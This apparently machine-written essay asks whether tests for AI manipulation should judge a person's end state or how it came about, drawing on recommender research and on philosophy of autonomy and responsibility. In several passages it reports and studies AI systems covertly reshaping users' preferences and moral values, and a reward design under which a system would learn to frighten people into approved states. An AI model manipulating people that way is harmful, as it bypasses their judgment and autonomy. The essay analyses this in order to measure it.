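# Should measures of AI manipulation judge a person's end state or how it came about?

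## Two people who end up alike

Manipulation is influence that works without a person's full awareness or understanding. Researchers usually contrast it with rational persuasion, in which honest arguments lead a person to hold a new belief as their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that they disagree about how to tell the two apart. This disagreement matters in practice because chatbots and recommender systems (the programs that choose what someone sees next on a video site or a news feed) can change what people believe and want, and researchers would like to measure when such a change amounts to manipulation. They could look at the person's end state or at the process that produced it. Philosophers have long argued over the closely related question of whether a person's past has any bearing on whether they govern themselves now.

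Nora Ammann (2023) argued in *Premise one* that human values are malleable, and the same sequence of essays later compares two invented people who both come to love jazz. Daniel is bored by jazz at first and secretly sleeps through parts of a concert he attends with a friend who adores it. But he suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts. He struggles to pay attention at first, but the music slowly begins to sound different to him, and he comes to love it as his friend does. Elsa also starts with no taste for jazz, but she comes to love it after joining a cult that venerates the love of jazz and uses psychological techniques and psychoactive drugs on its members until they love it.

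Suppose both of them are asked how much they like jazz, on a scale from 0 to 100, and both answer 90. A measure based on that answer gives them the same result. Whether that is a problem depends on what the measure is for. A concert promoter has no reason to care about the cult, but someone looking for manipulation does. Loving jazz is harmless, so if Elsa has a complaint, it is about what the cult did to her, and her score doesn't reflect that.

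An *end-state test* judges an influence only by the person's condition at a chosen time, while a *historical test* judges it by how that condition came about. Theories of justice draw a similar distinction. The philosopher Robert Nozick defended a historical account of who is entitled to what and contrasted it with "end-state" accounts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*. Schmidtz (2012), in *Nozick*, summarizes what Nozick called a current time-slice principle as one that assesses a distribution at a given moment. Such a principle does not distinguish between two equal bank balances, even if one of the owners stole the money.

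### What goes into the measure

The choice between the two tests involves a finer choice about what information to use. A measure can use the end state alone, the end state compared with a baseline, the trajectory, or the causal history.

A measure of the end state alone would record only the score of 90. Many systems already use something close to this. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that the usual measures of user engagement assign no value to changes in what the user wants. A recommender could completely overwrite someone's preferences and still count as performing well, so long as the person stayed engaged. Approval ratings have a similar weakness. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for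 ones that risked distorting users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe risks were rare. But among conversations that users had rated, those the researchers flagged as moderately or severely risky had a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline.

Asking people more direct questions may not help much. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) observes that a user under coercion may state her decision firmly, and that a user who has gradually handed over her judgment may be entirely satisfied with the arrangement. Elsa would presumably say yes if someone asked whether she was glad to love jazz.

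A *baseline* is the state or course of events with which one compares the actual one when measuring a change. In AI research the idea belongs to work on side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe an agent whose task is to get from one point to another quickly, with a vase standing in the shortest path. If the reward covers only speed, the agent breaks the vase. Their remedy is an *impact penalty*, a term subtracted from the reward in proportion to the change the agent makes in some part of the world. At each step the agent receives

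r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for the task, given the state s and the action a at time t. The term d measures how far the next state lies from the baseline state s′, and β sets how heavily that distance counts. If β is large enough, the penalty for breaking a vase outweighs the few seconds the agent saves by walking through it. The baseline might be the state of the world at the start, or the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing (an inaction policy). *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that such a baseline is a reference point for measuring impact, not a standard of good performance. A large distance therefore means a large effect, which may or may not be bad.

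The same baselines can be applied to a person's tastes instead of a vase. If Daniel and Elsa both began at 10, each has moved 80 points from the starting state. The change may well be the same when measured against what would have happened without the influence. Daniel might never have heard a concert without his friend, and Elsa would have gone on ignoring jazz without the cult. These comparisons measure the size of the effect and, with an inaction baseline, give some idea of who caused it. They leave out that the friend took Daniel to a concert while the cult drugged Elsa.

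Measuring distance from the inaction baseline can also miss the cult's influence altogether. If Elsa would have caught the enthusiasm from a neighbour in the same month and reached 90 without the cult, her distance is zero, even though the cult drugged her.

A *trajectory* is the sequence of a person's states over time, without the causes that link them. If Daniel and Elsa reported their liking for jazz every week, Daniel's scores might rise gradually while Elsa's jumped after her first weekend with the cult. That jump would be worth investigating. But the cult could raise the dose slowly, and then her scores might match Daniel's every week.

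Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue for judging AI systems by how people's preferences develop over time. They object to snapshots because a system can satisfy the preferences people express either by respecting their agency or by shaping what they want so that they comply. Their trajectories contain more than a series of scores. Each step includes the state of the world, the person's preferences and beliefs, the AI's action, and the way the AI frames options or presents information. Because the record includes the AI's actions, it already gives an analyst part of a causal history. The verdict still depends on how the analyst evaluates that record. One constraint Kanwal and Tran propose, reflective endorsement, requires that the person would stand by the whole trajectory, judging by their final preferences. Elsa's final preferences include the one the cult gave her,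 so she might well stand by the whole trajectory.

Experiments with real people often combine a trajectory with a baseline. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), participants in a "strict change" group, a "lenient change" group and a control group rated at three points in time how immoral certain acts were. The study found that chatbots could shift moral values in a chosen direction and that the shift persisted. The control group gives good reason to attribute the shift to the chatbot, but the ratings alone cannot show whether participants had met a good argument or a clever trick. This is one reason Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, count a model's manipulative cues separately from its effects on belief.

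The *causal history* is everything that produced the person's state, including the influencer's own actions. Elsa's contains the drugs and the techniques, while Daniel's contains a boring evening, a suspicion that he was missing something, and a decision to keep listening. This input distinguishes Elsa from Daniel in every version of the story, including those with the patient cult and the enthusiastic neighbour.

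Recording more states does not by itself reveal what caused them. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with neural networks in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. They trained the networks on 60,000 images of handwritten digits in which the colour of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind, but they could have been relying on either shape or ink colour. The researchers then edited individual digits to produce combinations that never occurred in the training data. On 26% of those edits, the networks' answers differed from labels based on shape, which is as often as labels based on ink colour did. The researchers also proved that more data of the original kind cannot show which feature the networks use if the combinations that would show it never appear, so finding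 out requires an intervention.

The corresponding questions about Daniel and Elsa are whether he could have given up after the second concert and whether her love of jazz would have survived a month without the drugs. Ammann's own criterion, whether the person directs the change and can still correct its course, depends largely on the first kind of question. Weekly scores can't answer either one, because Daniel never gave up and the cult never stopped giving Elsa the drugs. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) runs into the same difficulty with AI systems that learn from people's moral judgments. Those judgments shift over time, but only some of the shifts reflect authentic moral reasoning, and the developer has to understand the mechanism before deciding which ones the system should follow. A questionnaire can measure an end state in a minute, whereas establishing a causal history requires records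 that the influencer may not keep and claims about what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe in a single person.

### Autonomy and the past

Whether the expense is worth it depends partly on what *autonomy* is. Autonomous people govern themselves by their own values and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the usual requirements into competency conditions, such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity conditions, which concern whether the desires a person acts on are their own. Elsa may be perfectly competent at choosing between two recordings, so the doubt is about whether the desire she acts on is authentic.

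On the *present-state view*, also called the time-slice, structural or internalist view, a person's autonomy at a time depends only on their psychology at that time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes one family of such accounts, which holds that people govern themselves when their motives fit their own point of view on what they are doing, regardless of where that point of view came from. On the *historical view*, two people with the same present psychology can differ in autonomy because of their pasts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *State of the Art*, which surveys the same split in debates about free will and responsibility, compares the present-state kind of property to weight or shape and the historical kind to a sunburn or a genuine dollar bill. We can weigh a loaf of bread without knowing how it was made, but we can't tell whether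 a burn is a sunburn without knowing whether the sun caused it.

The jazz pair does not settle this dispute, because two people can share a taste and still differ psychologically in other ways. Elsa may be unable to question her love of jazz, or may panic at the thought of leaving the cult. A defender of the present-state view can cite these facts about her present condition to explain why she is worse off than Daniel, and a thorough enough end-state test could detect them. A harder test is the case of what Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, calls psychological twins. These are two people with exactly similar mental structures, one of whom developed hers in the ordinary way while a neurologist or a team of brainwashers implanted the other's against her will. Weimer thinks that only their histories can distinguish them. Some defenders of the present-state view reply that the twins do not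 need to be distinguished, and others look for a capacity that the victim must lack.

Even if the present-state view is right, it is of limited help in designing a measure. The view concerns a person's whole psychology, while a practical test has only a handful of questions. Elsa could differ from Daniel in many ways that bear on her autonomy and still give the same answers.

### What turns on the choice

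An end-state test accepts any method that produces an approved state. Suppose a developer approves of users who exercise and hold accurate beliefs about their health, and rewards an AI system whenever a user reaches that condition. The system gets the same reward for frightening people into it as for explaining the evidence, so if fright works faster, training will tend to favour fright. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar pressure on recommenders that optimise for long-term engagement. Because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, the system has an incentive to move users toward the easier ones. Someone also has to choose the approved state. Choosing "no change" does not avoid the problem, because it counts against Daniel's weeks of listening, and Carroll and colleagues reject the idea of a system that actively tries to keep people's preferences from changing.

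Under a historical test, nobody has to decide whether loving jazz is good, but someone still has to decide which ways of coming to love it are acceptable, and that is easy only in extreme cases. The essays that describe Daniel and Elsa also describe Finley, who has no particular view of jazz until a recommender system starts showing videos about its joys. A few weeks later Finley is obsessed, going to concerts and reading books about jazz. Nobody drugged or coerced Finley, but Finley never set out to explore jazz as Daniel did, the company's commercial interests shaped the recommendations, and platforms of this sort can encourage compulsive use.

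*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) identifies four possible axes for defining manipulation by an AI: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The recommender plausibly had an incentive to change Finley's tastes, since an obsessed viewer watches more. It is doubtful that it had anything like an intention. The influence was covert to the extent that Finley did not know why the videos kept coming, and it may have done no harm. Anyone using a historical test has to decide which of these axes count and how much. If harm counts, the test depends partly on Finley's end state.

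A historical test, which judges how a change came about, can also rule out outcomes that nearly everyone would welcome. Ammann considers a button that would magically turn everyone in the world against war. A historical test would forbid pressing it unless it somehow worked through a process that was legitimate for each person it changed. Ammann accepts that loss, arguing that giving up the test would risk much worse.

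## Brainwashed people and the argument that history matters

The best-known version of the present-state view comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued in 1971 that free will is a matter of how a person's desires fit together. *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) sets out his account. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something or to refrain from it. These desires often conflict, as when someone wants both to exercise now and to relax now. A person's *will* is whichever first-order desire moves them to act. A *second-order desire* is a desire about one's own desires. For example, someone who doesn't feel like exercising may wish that she did. A *second-order volition* is a person's desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves them to act.

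On this account, a person has free will when the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by. Pomona College's notes on Frankfurt give the example of an addict who takes a drug although he wants to be moved by his desire to abstain. His will is not free, because it is not the will he wants. A "wanton", who acts on whichever desire is strongest, also lacks free will, because he has no second-order volitions, or wants about which desire should move him.

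A person who forms a second-order volition *identifies* with a desire, which means that she makes it her own. The philosopher Gary Watson asked where a second-order volition gets the authority to do this, since it is only another desire, and a person could be as detached from it as the addict is from his craving. She would then seem to need a third-order volition, and so on without end. Frankfurt's early answer was that a "decisive commitment" stops the series, which Watson called arbitrary. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, reports that Frankfurt later conceded that the idea was "terribly obscure". Frankfurt's later account relies on wholeheartedness, which roughly means having no remaining conflict about the desire.

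In both versions, everything that matters is in the person's head at the time of action. One remark in the 1971 paper suggests that history matters too. Frankfurt writes that a person may feel the lack of free will on realizing that the match between his will and his second-order volitions is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". But Frankfurt accepts in the same paper, as Cyr points out, that somebody else could be responsible for the fact that a person has free will. He later wrote that how the conditions that lead someone to choose came about doesn't affect how autonomous the choice is. On this view, if Elsa loves jazz wholeheartedly, she is as free in loving it as Daniel is.

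### Ann and Beth, Chuck and Sally

Alfred Mele, the philosopher who has done most to develop the case against this view, tells two stories about pairs of people. Cyr's *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility* retells the first. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but she values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has refined over years of careful reflection. She finds her life rich and varied, and is confident that working Ann's hours would ruin it. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. Without telling either of them, he hires psychologists, who conclude that Ann is driven by her unusual hierarchy of values. A team of brainwashers then installs the same hierarchy in Beth and removes every value that competes with it. Soon afterwards, Beth stays at the office into the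 evening to review a journal manuscript, which she would never have done before.

In the second story, Chuck enjoyed torturing animals as a boy but sometimes felt guilty or squeamish about it. He admired people who do as they please and despised conventional morality, so he set out to rid himself of his doubts, and he succeeded. Today he stalks and kills a homeless man. Sally goes to bed one of the kindest people on Earth, someone who could not bring herself to seriously hurt anyone. While she sleeps, a team of psychologists replaces her values with Chuck's but leaves her memories intact. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. She had always found him unpleasant, but the desire surprises her. On reflection, she sees that it fits her values perfectly and finds no reason to hold back, provided she can get away with it. She kills him that afternoon.

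De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, expect many readers to judge that Chuck is responsible for the killing he commits but Sally is not responsible for hers. Yet Sally can meet all of Frankfurt's conditions. She wants to kill George, she wants that desire to move her, and it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism*, such cases also challenge the accounts of Susan Wolf and John Fischer.

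The argument that historical theorists draw from either pair can be put in four steps:

1. After the brainwashing, Beth is not autonomous with respect to her new values, or not responsible for what she does because of them.
2. Ann is autonomous with respect to the same values, and responsible for what she does because of them.
3. Beth's present psychology matches Ann's in every way that bears on autonomy or responsibility.
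4. So the difference between them must lie outside their present psychology, in how they came to have their values.

The first step treats autonomy and responsibility as the same thing, as much of this literature does, but they may be different. According to De Marco and Cyr, John Fischer has argued that our reactions to victims of manipulation reflect their loss of autonomy, and that a person can be responsible without being autonomous. Someone who agrees could blame Sally for killing George and still deny that she was governing herself. Arguments that Sally is blameworthy therefore don't automatically show that she is autonomous, and the question of her autonomy is more closely related to manipulation.

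Few people deny that Ann is autonomous, but some philosophers are committed to doubting that she is responsible. Galen Strawson and Neil Levy have each argued that luck is too pervasive for anyone to be responsible for anything. Other philosophers use stories like Sally's to attack *compatibilism*, the view that people can be free and responsible even if the past and the laws of nature fix everything they do. They argue that a manipulated person is not responsible, and that there is no relevant difference between her and an ordinary person whose actions are all fixed in this way. If these philosophers are right, it may be that neither Ann nor Beth is responsible, and comparing them would not show whether history matters. But then nobody's past could make them responsible, and the dispute between historical and present-state views of responsibility would lose most of its interest.

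### Are they really twins?

The claim that the two women match deserves more suspicion, because the psychologists copied only a system of values. Sally still remembers a lifetime of kindness, which Chuck never had, and Beth still remembers why she used to go home at five.

David Shoemaker, who defends the present-state view, looks for the difference in the victim's abilities. He suggests that implanted attitudes are not open to critical reflection and change, and that someone who can't reflect critically on her motives is not an autonomous agent. Weimer replies that the brainwashers need not remove this ability. They can make the new values so central to the victim that she judges everything else in her life by them and seldom thinks to judge the values themselves. Most people treat their deepest values in much the same way, so a test strict enough to classify Beth as non-autonomous on this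 ground would probably classify Ann the same way.

*Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility* (Matheson 2018) gives the memories a larger role. Matheson proposes that a person owns a mental item, such as a desire, if and only if it is part of, or partly grounded by, a coherent set of psychological states. He explains coherence through an ideal narrator, an imaginary storyteller who knows everything in a person's mind when she acts. If the narrator can tell an intelligible story about why she acted, drawing on her memories and plans as well as her immediate motive, the action comes from a coherent psychology. A coherent psychology can still contain conflicts, such as wanting and not wanting to give to charity, since people can be responsible for acting on either side of them.

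This works well when the manipulation is small. Larry goes on stage with a hypnotist to cure his fear of clowns, but the hypnotist instead implants a few mental states that will make him rob a bank the next day. Larry wants to rob the bank and wants to act on that desire, so he meets Frankfurt's conditions. But the narrator can say almost nothing else to explain the robbery, because Larry has never been the sort of person who robs banks and has no plans for the money. Matheson concludes that Larry does not own the desire and is not responsible. Harry, by contrast, robs banks regularly, and the hypnotist merely makes his usual reasons seem more pressing. Harry owns what he does, since a motivational poster could have had the same effect.

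So a present-state view can excuse Larry without looking at his past, and in principle an end-state test could detect what is wrong with him. Sally's case is harder for such a view. Matheson discusses a version of it under another name and thinks Mele describes it in too little detail. Matheson argues that a kind person who woke up with a killer's values would be horrified or would suspect a mental illness, and that her memories would not explain the change. Her story of her own life would be incoherent, so she would not own the killing.

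But if the psychologists also gave Sally false memories of a cruel life, her psychology would be coherent, and Matheson sees no good reason to deny that she is responsible. He adds that, on a common theory of personal identity, the killer would be a different person because so little of the old Sally would remain. If someone insists that Sally is coherent even with her real memories, he answers that the change in her values still makes her a different person for practical purposes. He thinks we are reluctant to blame her because we are thinking of the sweet woman who went to bed the night before.

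A historical theorist can reply that this lets a team make its victim own her new desires by manipulating her more thoroughly. If the team leaves her memories in place, she doesn't own the desires, but if it also adds false memories, she does, although it has interfered with her more. Matheson's appeal to a new person answers only part of this objection, because he grants that a single false memory might be enough. If Sally seemed to remember a sudden religious conversion, the narrator could set her kind past aside, and she would arguably be the same person and own the killing. Matheson compares her to Paul on the road to Damascus and accepts the result, arguing that false memories play the same role in ordinary people's psychology as true ones. He may be right about coherence, but a person whose conversion never took place has a complaint that Paul lacks, and it is hard to state that complaint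 without mentioning what happened to her.

### Could the brainwashed person be autonomous anyway?

Some defenders of the present-state view, including Frankfurt and Manuel Vargas, accept the twins case as described but deny that the victim is excused. Cyr quotes Vargas on a variation in which Beth has evil values for just one day. Vargas thinks she is responsible for the evil she does that day, because she has the control that responsibility requires and acts with ill will. Cyr also discusses David Brink's example of Fig, a woman whose psychosis has given her delusions that Professor Plum is a threat, but who is too unwell to act on them. Someone then alters her mind, bypassing her agency, so that she can respond to reasons again, and in that state she kills Plum. Brink holds her fully responsible.

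*Bypassing* means changing a person's attitudes without engaging the person's capacity to assess and control them. It does not always reduce a person's autonomy, because in Fig's case it restores that capacity. Her case differs from Beth's, though, since the intervention did not supply the hostility behind the killing.

Michael McKenna has defended Frankfurt's side at greatest length, partly by imagining people who come into existence as adults with no past. De Marco and Cyr describe two of his other arguments, one of which concerns what people are responsible *for*. Chuck is responsible for killing a man and also for having made himself into someone who would. Sally is just as responsible for her killing, but not for her character, so she is responsible for less overall. On this account, we correctly sense that she is less responsible than Chuck, but we mistakenly apply this to the killing.

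McKenna's other argument reverses one by Derk Pereboom, who described four cases in which a man called Plum decides to kill someone for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish. In the second they program him in advance, in the third a selfish society raises him, and in the fourth he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Pereboom starts from the judgment that Plum is not responsible in the first case and argues that nothing relevant changes between the cases. McKenna starts from the ordinary man instead. An open-minded person should be undecided about whether he is responsible and, if nothing relevant changes, should be undecided about the man the neuroscientists manipulate too. McKenna adds that people's intuitions developed alongside ordinary practices and may be unreliable in such strange cases. This weakens confidence that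 Beth is not responsible, but it does not show that she is. It also has little force against historical theorists, who think that something relevant does change when neuroscientists bypass a man's judgment. McKenna may have become more sympathetic to their position, since Matheson lists a 2016 paper of McKenna's among the defences of a historical requirement.

Cyr's own argument relies on *constitutive luck*, which is luck in what kind of person one is. Small children are not responsible for anything. When they first do something they are responsible for, they do it with a character they are not responsible for having. So unless nobody is ever responsible, people can be responsible for what they do even if their character is entirely a matter of luck. Cyr sees no relevant difference between a child at that moment and Beth just after her brainwashing, and concludes that Beth can be responsible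 too.

*Carving a Life from Legacy* makes the same point through a short story by Greg Egan. Its narrator, Mark, has brain damage that leaves him unable to feel pleasure. Doctors repair it with a network modelled on the brains of four thousand dead men, and at first he likes everything and finds everyone beautiful. Software then lets him adjust his own tastes, and he chooses to fall in love with a customer at the bookshop where he works. He worries that the choice wasn't really his, but eventually decides that his parents and millions of ancestors had already shaped his mind, and that everyone has to make a life from an inheritance like this. Cyr agrees. The story is a limited analogy for Beth, because Mark consented to the operation and afterwards had more control over his preferences than most people have, whereas Beth was never asked for her consent.

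Mele answers that children have some control over their developing values, even before they are responsible for anything, because they can notice the consequences of their actions and adjust. A brainwashed person has no such control over the values the brainwashers give her. Cyr tests this answer with two imagined boys. Little Tony has grown up in the normal way and is about to perform his first responsible action. Little Anton is exactly like Tony, except that someone has just manipulated Anton into having the same values. Mele's position implies that Tony is responsible for his action and Anton is not. Cyr thinks this is wrong, because neither boy is responsible for his values and they are otherwise the same, but expects historical theorists to disagree.

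They have some reason to. Cyr makes a good point about whether Tony deserves blame, since control too weak to make him responsible for his values seems a poor basis for holding him responsible now. But a few years of trying things and learning from them, even as a child, seem to help make Tony's values his own.

Cyr only partly agrees with Frankfurt, holding that a person's history can't by itself remove responsibility but can reduce it. On Cyr's view, control comes in degrees, and someone whose character came to her by luck has less control over the actions that result from it. Beth is therefore responsible for reviewing the manuscript, but less so than Ann would be. Cyr compares this to the way readers judge a villain less harshly after learning about his childhood. Similarly, a cruel man who undergoes a sudden conversion and then does something good deserves some credit, but less than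 a person who had worked to become good.

Cyr calls this position "history-sensitive structuralism", because a person's present structure settles whether she is responsible at all. But two people with the same present psychology can still differ in how responsible they are because of their pasts, which is all that the historical view claims. Of the replies that accept Beth as responsible, Cyr's best explains why her case seems so different from Ann's, but it is inconsistent with the claim that only the present matters.

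### What a person's history would have to contain

Anyone who argues that history matters has to say which histories are bad. Matheson distinguishes *positive* requirements, on which a person must have a certain kind of past, from *negative* ones, on which she need only lack a certain kind.

Mele's requirement is negative. As Weimer sets it out, a person has a value autonomously only if she has it authentically, and she doesn't if she is "compelled" to have it, in a special sense of the word. The two clauses of Mele's condition for being compelled that matter most here are that she acquired the value in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, and that the bypassing left her practically unable to shed it. Those capacities include assessing and revising values rationally and identifying with them after informed reflection. She is practically unable to shed a value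 if she can't bring about the conditions that would let her give it up and those conditions won't arise on their own.

The second clause concerns the present, so an examiner applying Mele's condition has to look at the person's current mind as well as her past. Ann may be as unable as Beth to stop caring about philosophy, but Ann's inability, unlike Beth's, did not come from bypassing. If a brainwashed person could easily drop her new values, her brainwashers would not have compelled her in this sense, however crude their methods were.

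A good history is not enough to make a desire autonomous either. Mele describes Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful thought to make herself a heroin addict so that she can experience addiction. Later she concludes that the experiment is too dangerous and tries to end it, but she can't get rid of the craving. Her desire is no longer autonomous, even though she developed it autonomously. Mele proposes that a person autonomously keeps a desire over a period only if she is able to get rid of it or does not rationally judge it best to get rid of it. Beth meets this condition after her brainwashing, since she sees nothing wrong with her new values, so the condition can only supplement one about how the desire came about.

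The best-known positive requirement comes from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998), which holds that a person is responsible for an action when it comes from her own mechanism, such as practical deliberation or habit, and that mechanism is suitably responsive to reasons. The responsiveness condition concerns the present. Roughly, the mechanism must recognize a stable pattern of reasons and be able to produce a different action in response to at least some of them. The requirement that the mechanism be her own is historical, because she must at some point have *taken responsibility* for it. She does this by coming to see herself as an agent whose choices affect the world, and by accepting that others may fairly praise or resent her for how she uses that power. Her view of herself must also rest on appropriate evidence.

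Whether this excuses Sally depends on what counts as a mechanism. If the psychologists gave her a new one, she has had no chance to take responsibility for it. But if her mechanism is deliberation, she has been using it and taking responsibility for it all her adult life, and the psychologists changed only what she bases it on. A positive requirement also implies that a person with no past cannot be responsible for anything, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

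John Christman proposed a different test, in which the person judges her own history. In the original version, as Weimer summarizes it, an attitude is autonomous if the person approved, or would have approved, of how it developed, and her approval did not come from a lack of rationality or self-awareness. In the revised version, an attitude is autonomous only if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on it critically over some time, with an adequate description of how she came to have it.

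The revised test has obvious appeal, because someone who learned that her fear of a neighbour came from a forged letter would probably disown it. Weimer objects that the person would respond with her present mind, which the brainwashers have already altered. Beth may well be grateful to learn what the dean did, since by her new standards he rescued her from wasting her talent. Sally, who now thinks morality is for weaklings, would probably not care. The revised test uses information about history, but it relies on the judgment of someone whom that history may have corrupted. The original version does better if it asks whether Beth would have approved before she changed, because she would certainly have refused. But asking this would also count against some changes for the better. Chuck as he is now would refuse any process likely to make him gentle, including an honest argument, if he saw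 where it was leading.

### Carl's snacks

Complete overnight brainwashing is the easiest case for a historical condition, but Mele also describes a much milder case. Carl has resolved not to eat snacks for six months. He gets a couple of medium-strength urges a day and gives in to one on about one day in ten. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) discusses a version in which a manipulator gives him roughly one additional urge a day by flashing subliminal messages at him. Carl gives in to these about 5% of the time, which is about the same rate as for his own urges.

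The messages clearly bypass Carl's judgment, but Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating a snack should depend on whether his urge was natural. A condition that excused people whenever an action resulted from bypassing would excuse Carl, and probably a great deal of everyday behaviour, because many ordinary influences work without anyone noticing. Mele's condition more sensibly does not excuse him, because the urges pass and he can resist them, so he is not stuck with them. Fischer and Ravizza can say that he gives in through the same weakness he has always been responsible for. Christman's test is less helpful, because Carl would disown the induced urges if he learned where they came from, but he already disowns the natural ones.

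Cyr thinks the case still causes trouble for Mele. One could construct a series of cases between Carl and Beth, each with a slightly more effective message than the last. If Carl is fully responsible and Beth is not responsible at all, there may have to be a sharp cutoff in the series, with no obvious place for it. Letting responsibility decline by degrees avoids this problem. Mele could perhaps adopt the same solution, and a historical condition that comes in degrees seems more believable in any case.

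A verdict about Carl's responsibility also leaves out the manipulator's effect on how much he eats. Carl would normally eat about three snacks a month. One extra urge a day, each with a 5% chance of leading to a snack, adds one or two more. The manipulator has therefore increased his snacking by about half without making him less responsible for any single snack.

### Bypassing, or the presence of a manipulator?

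Some philosophers think Beth and Sally are excused because they were victims of other people, not because their capacities were bypassed. Two cases support opposite conclusions. Natalie is as sweet as Sally was until an electromagnetic storm changes her overnight in the same way, and she too wakes up and kills her neighbour. If Natalie isn't responsible, that can't be because someone manipulated her. Ernie grows up normally from a zygote that a goddess designed so that he would perform a particular action thirty years later. Nothing ever bypasses his capacities, so bypassing can't be the explanation if he is less responsible than an ordinary man with an identical life.

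Gideon Yaffe has tried to explain how being shaped by a manipulator differs from being shaped by bad luck. He imagines someone who confines a child to a dark room so that he grows up docile and never threatens a certain monarch. Another child ends up in the same conditions by misfortune. If the first child began to develop differently, his captor would put him back on course, but nobody would do this to the second. The first child therefore has fewer possible lives open to him. De Marco and Cyr object that Sally's psychologists need not watch over her in this way. They could die as soon as they had finished, and she would seem no freer. A watchful manipulator is also not enough to excuse someone. In a well-known thought experiment by Frankfurt, a neuroscientist stands ready to make a man choose a certain way but never has to intervene, because the man makes that choice by himself. Many philosophers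 think he is responsible for it.

The storm case seems more informative than the goddess case. Natalie, like Sally, has lost the values she had developed over her life, and the loss is the same whether or not anyone intended it. De Marco has examined a range of changes caused by natural forces and finds that they give someone who cares about bypassing no reason to start caring about manipulators instead. Ernie, by contrast, has lost nothing, and philosophers disagree about whether he is excused at all. A manipulator's presence obviously does matter to the separate question of whether the manipulator acted wrongly.

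Psychologists have tested which of these features ordinary people respond to. In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, Murray and Lombrozo (2017) ran seven online experiments, each with 480 American participants. Each participant read one of six short stories in which one cause leads a second to bring about someone's death. In one story, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperate to kill, and he knocks a table into another man, who dies. In the contrasting version, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman kills the man to avoid being scalded. Participants rated the businessman's moral responsibility, free will, blame and causal role from 1 to 7. The four ratings averaged 5.74 in the pigeon version and 3.52 in the tourist version.

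The tourist differs from the pigeon in many ways, so the other six experiments added the differences one at a time. Whether the first person was human, acted intentionally, or foresaw the effect on the second made no reliable difference to the second person's rating. The average rating fell slightly, from 4.93 to 4.53, when the first person intended the second's action. When the first person intended the death as well, it fell from 5.44 to 4.87 in stories where the second person also intended the death. The last experiment isolated bypassing. In both versions the tourist planned for the businessman to kill Cedric, but in one he dropped a nut, expecting the businessman to kill rather than be scalded, and in the other he used the drug. The rating fell from 5.42 with the nut to 3.63 with the drug, and the rating for free will alone fell from 5.23 to 2.78. Among the stories in which the second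 person meant to kill, only those with bypassing produced averages below the midpoint of 4.

People therefore seem to treat bypassing as especially excusing and a manipulator's intentions as a smaller factor. Murray and Lombrozo also cite an earlier study by Adam Feltz in which a brain tumour reduced responsibility less than a deliberate manipulator did, so the presence of a manipulator may itself reduce responsibility in people's eyes. These findings do not show that the common reaction is correct, and Frankfurt would presumably say that most people are mistaken about the businessman. The average of 3.63 is also not far below neutral, which fits Cyr's idea of reduced responsibility at least as well as Mele's idea of no responsibility.

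The stories also don't show whether participants were responding to the businessman's past or to the odd state of mind it produced. The drug gives him one overwhelming desire that has nothing to do with the rest of his life, which makes him more like Larry than like Beth. Matheson's ideal narrator could not explain why the businessman killed Cedric either, so a present-state view with an ownership condition also predicts low ratings. To distinguish the two views, researchers would have to ask people about a victim whose new values fit together as well as Ann's do.

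## People created without a past and the argument against a history requirement

Beth, the philosopher whose dean hired brainwashers to make her work harder, has a past that seems to count against her being morally responsible. Defenders of the present-state view can answer with the case of someone who has no past. McKenna (2012), in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*, describes Suzie Instant, whom a god creates in a single moment as a healthy thirty-year-old woman. She would seem ordinary to anyone who met her. She has many beliefs about a life she never lived, including a twelfth birthday on which her father bought her a pony. She has firm values and is proud of the years of effort she thinks she put into forming them. She controls herself well, responds to a wide range of reasons, and usually acts on the desires she wants to act on.

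Some of Suzie's values are *unsheddable*, meaning she can't give them up at will. McKenna thinks most people are like this, since nobody can just decide to stop caring about a husband or wife. Suppose Suzie has to choose between working on an article all weekend and going to her beloved sister's wedding. She stays home and works, in line with one of her unsheddable values, although she could have gone to the wedding.

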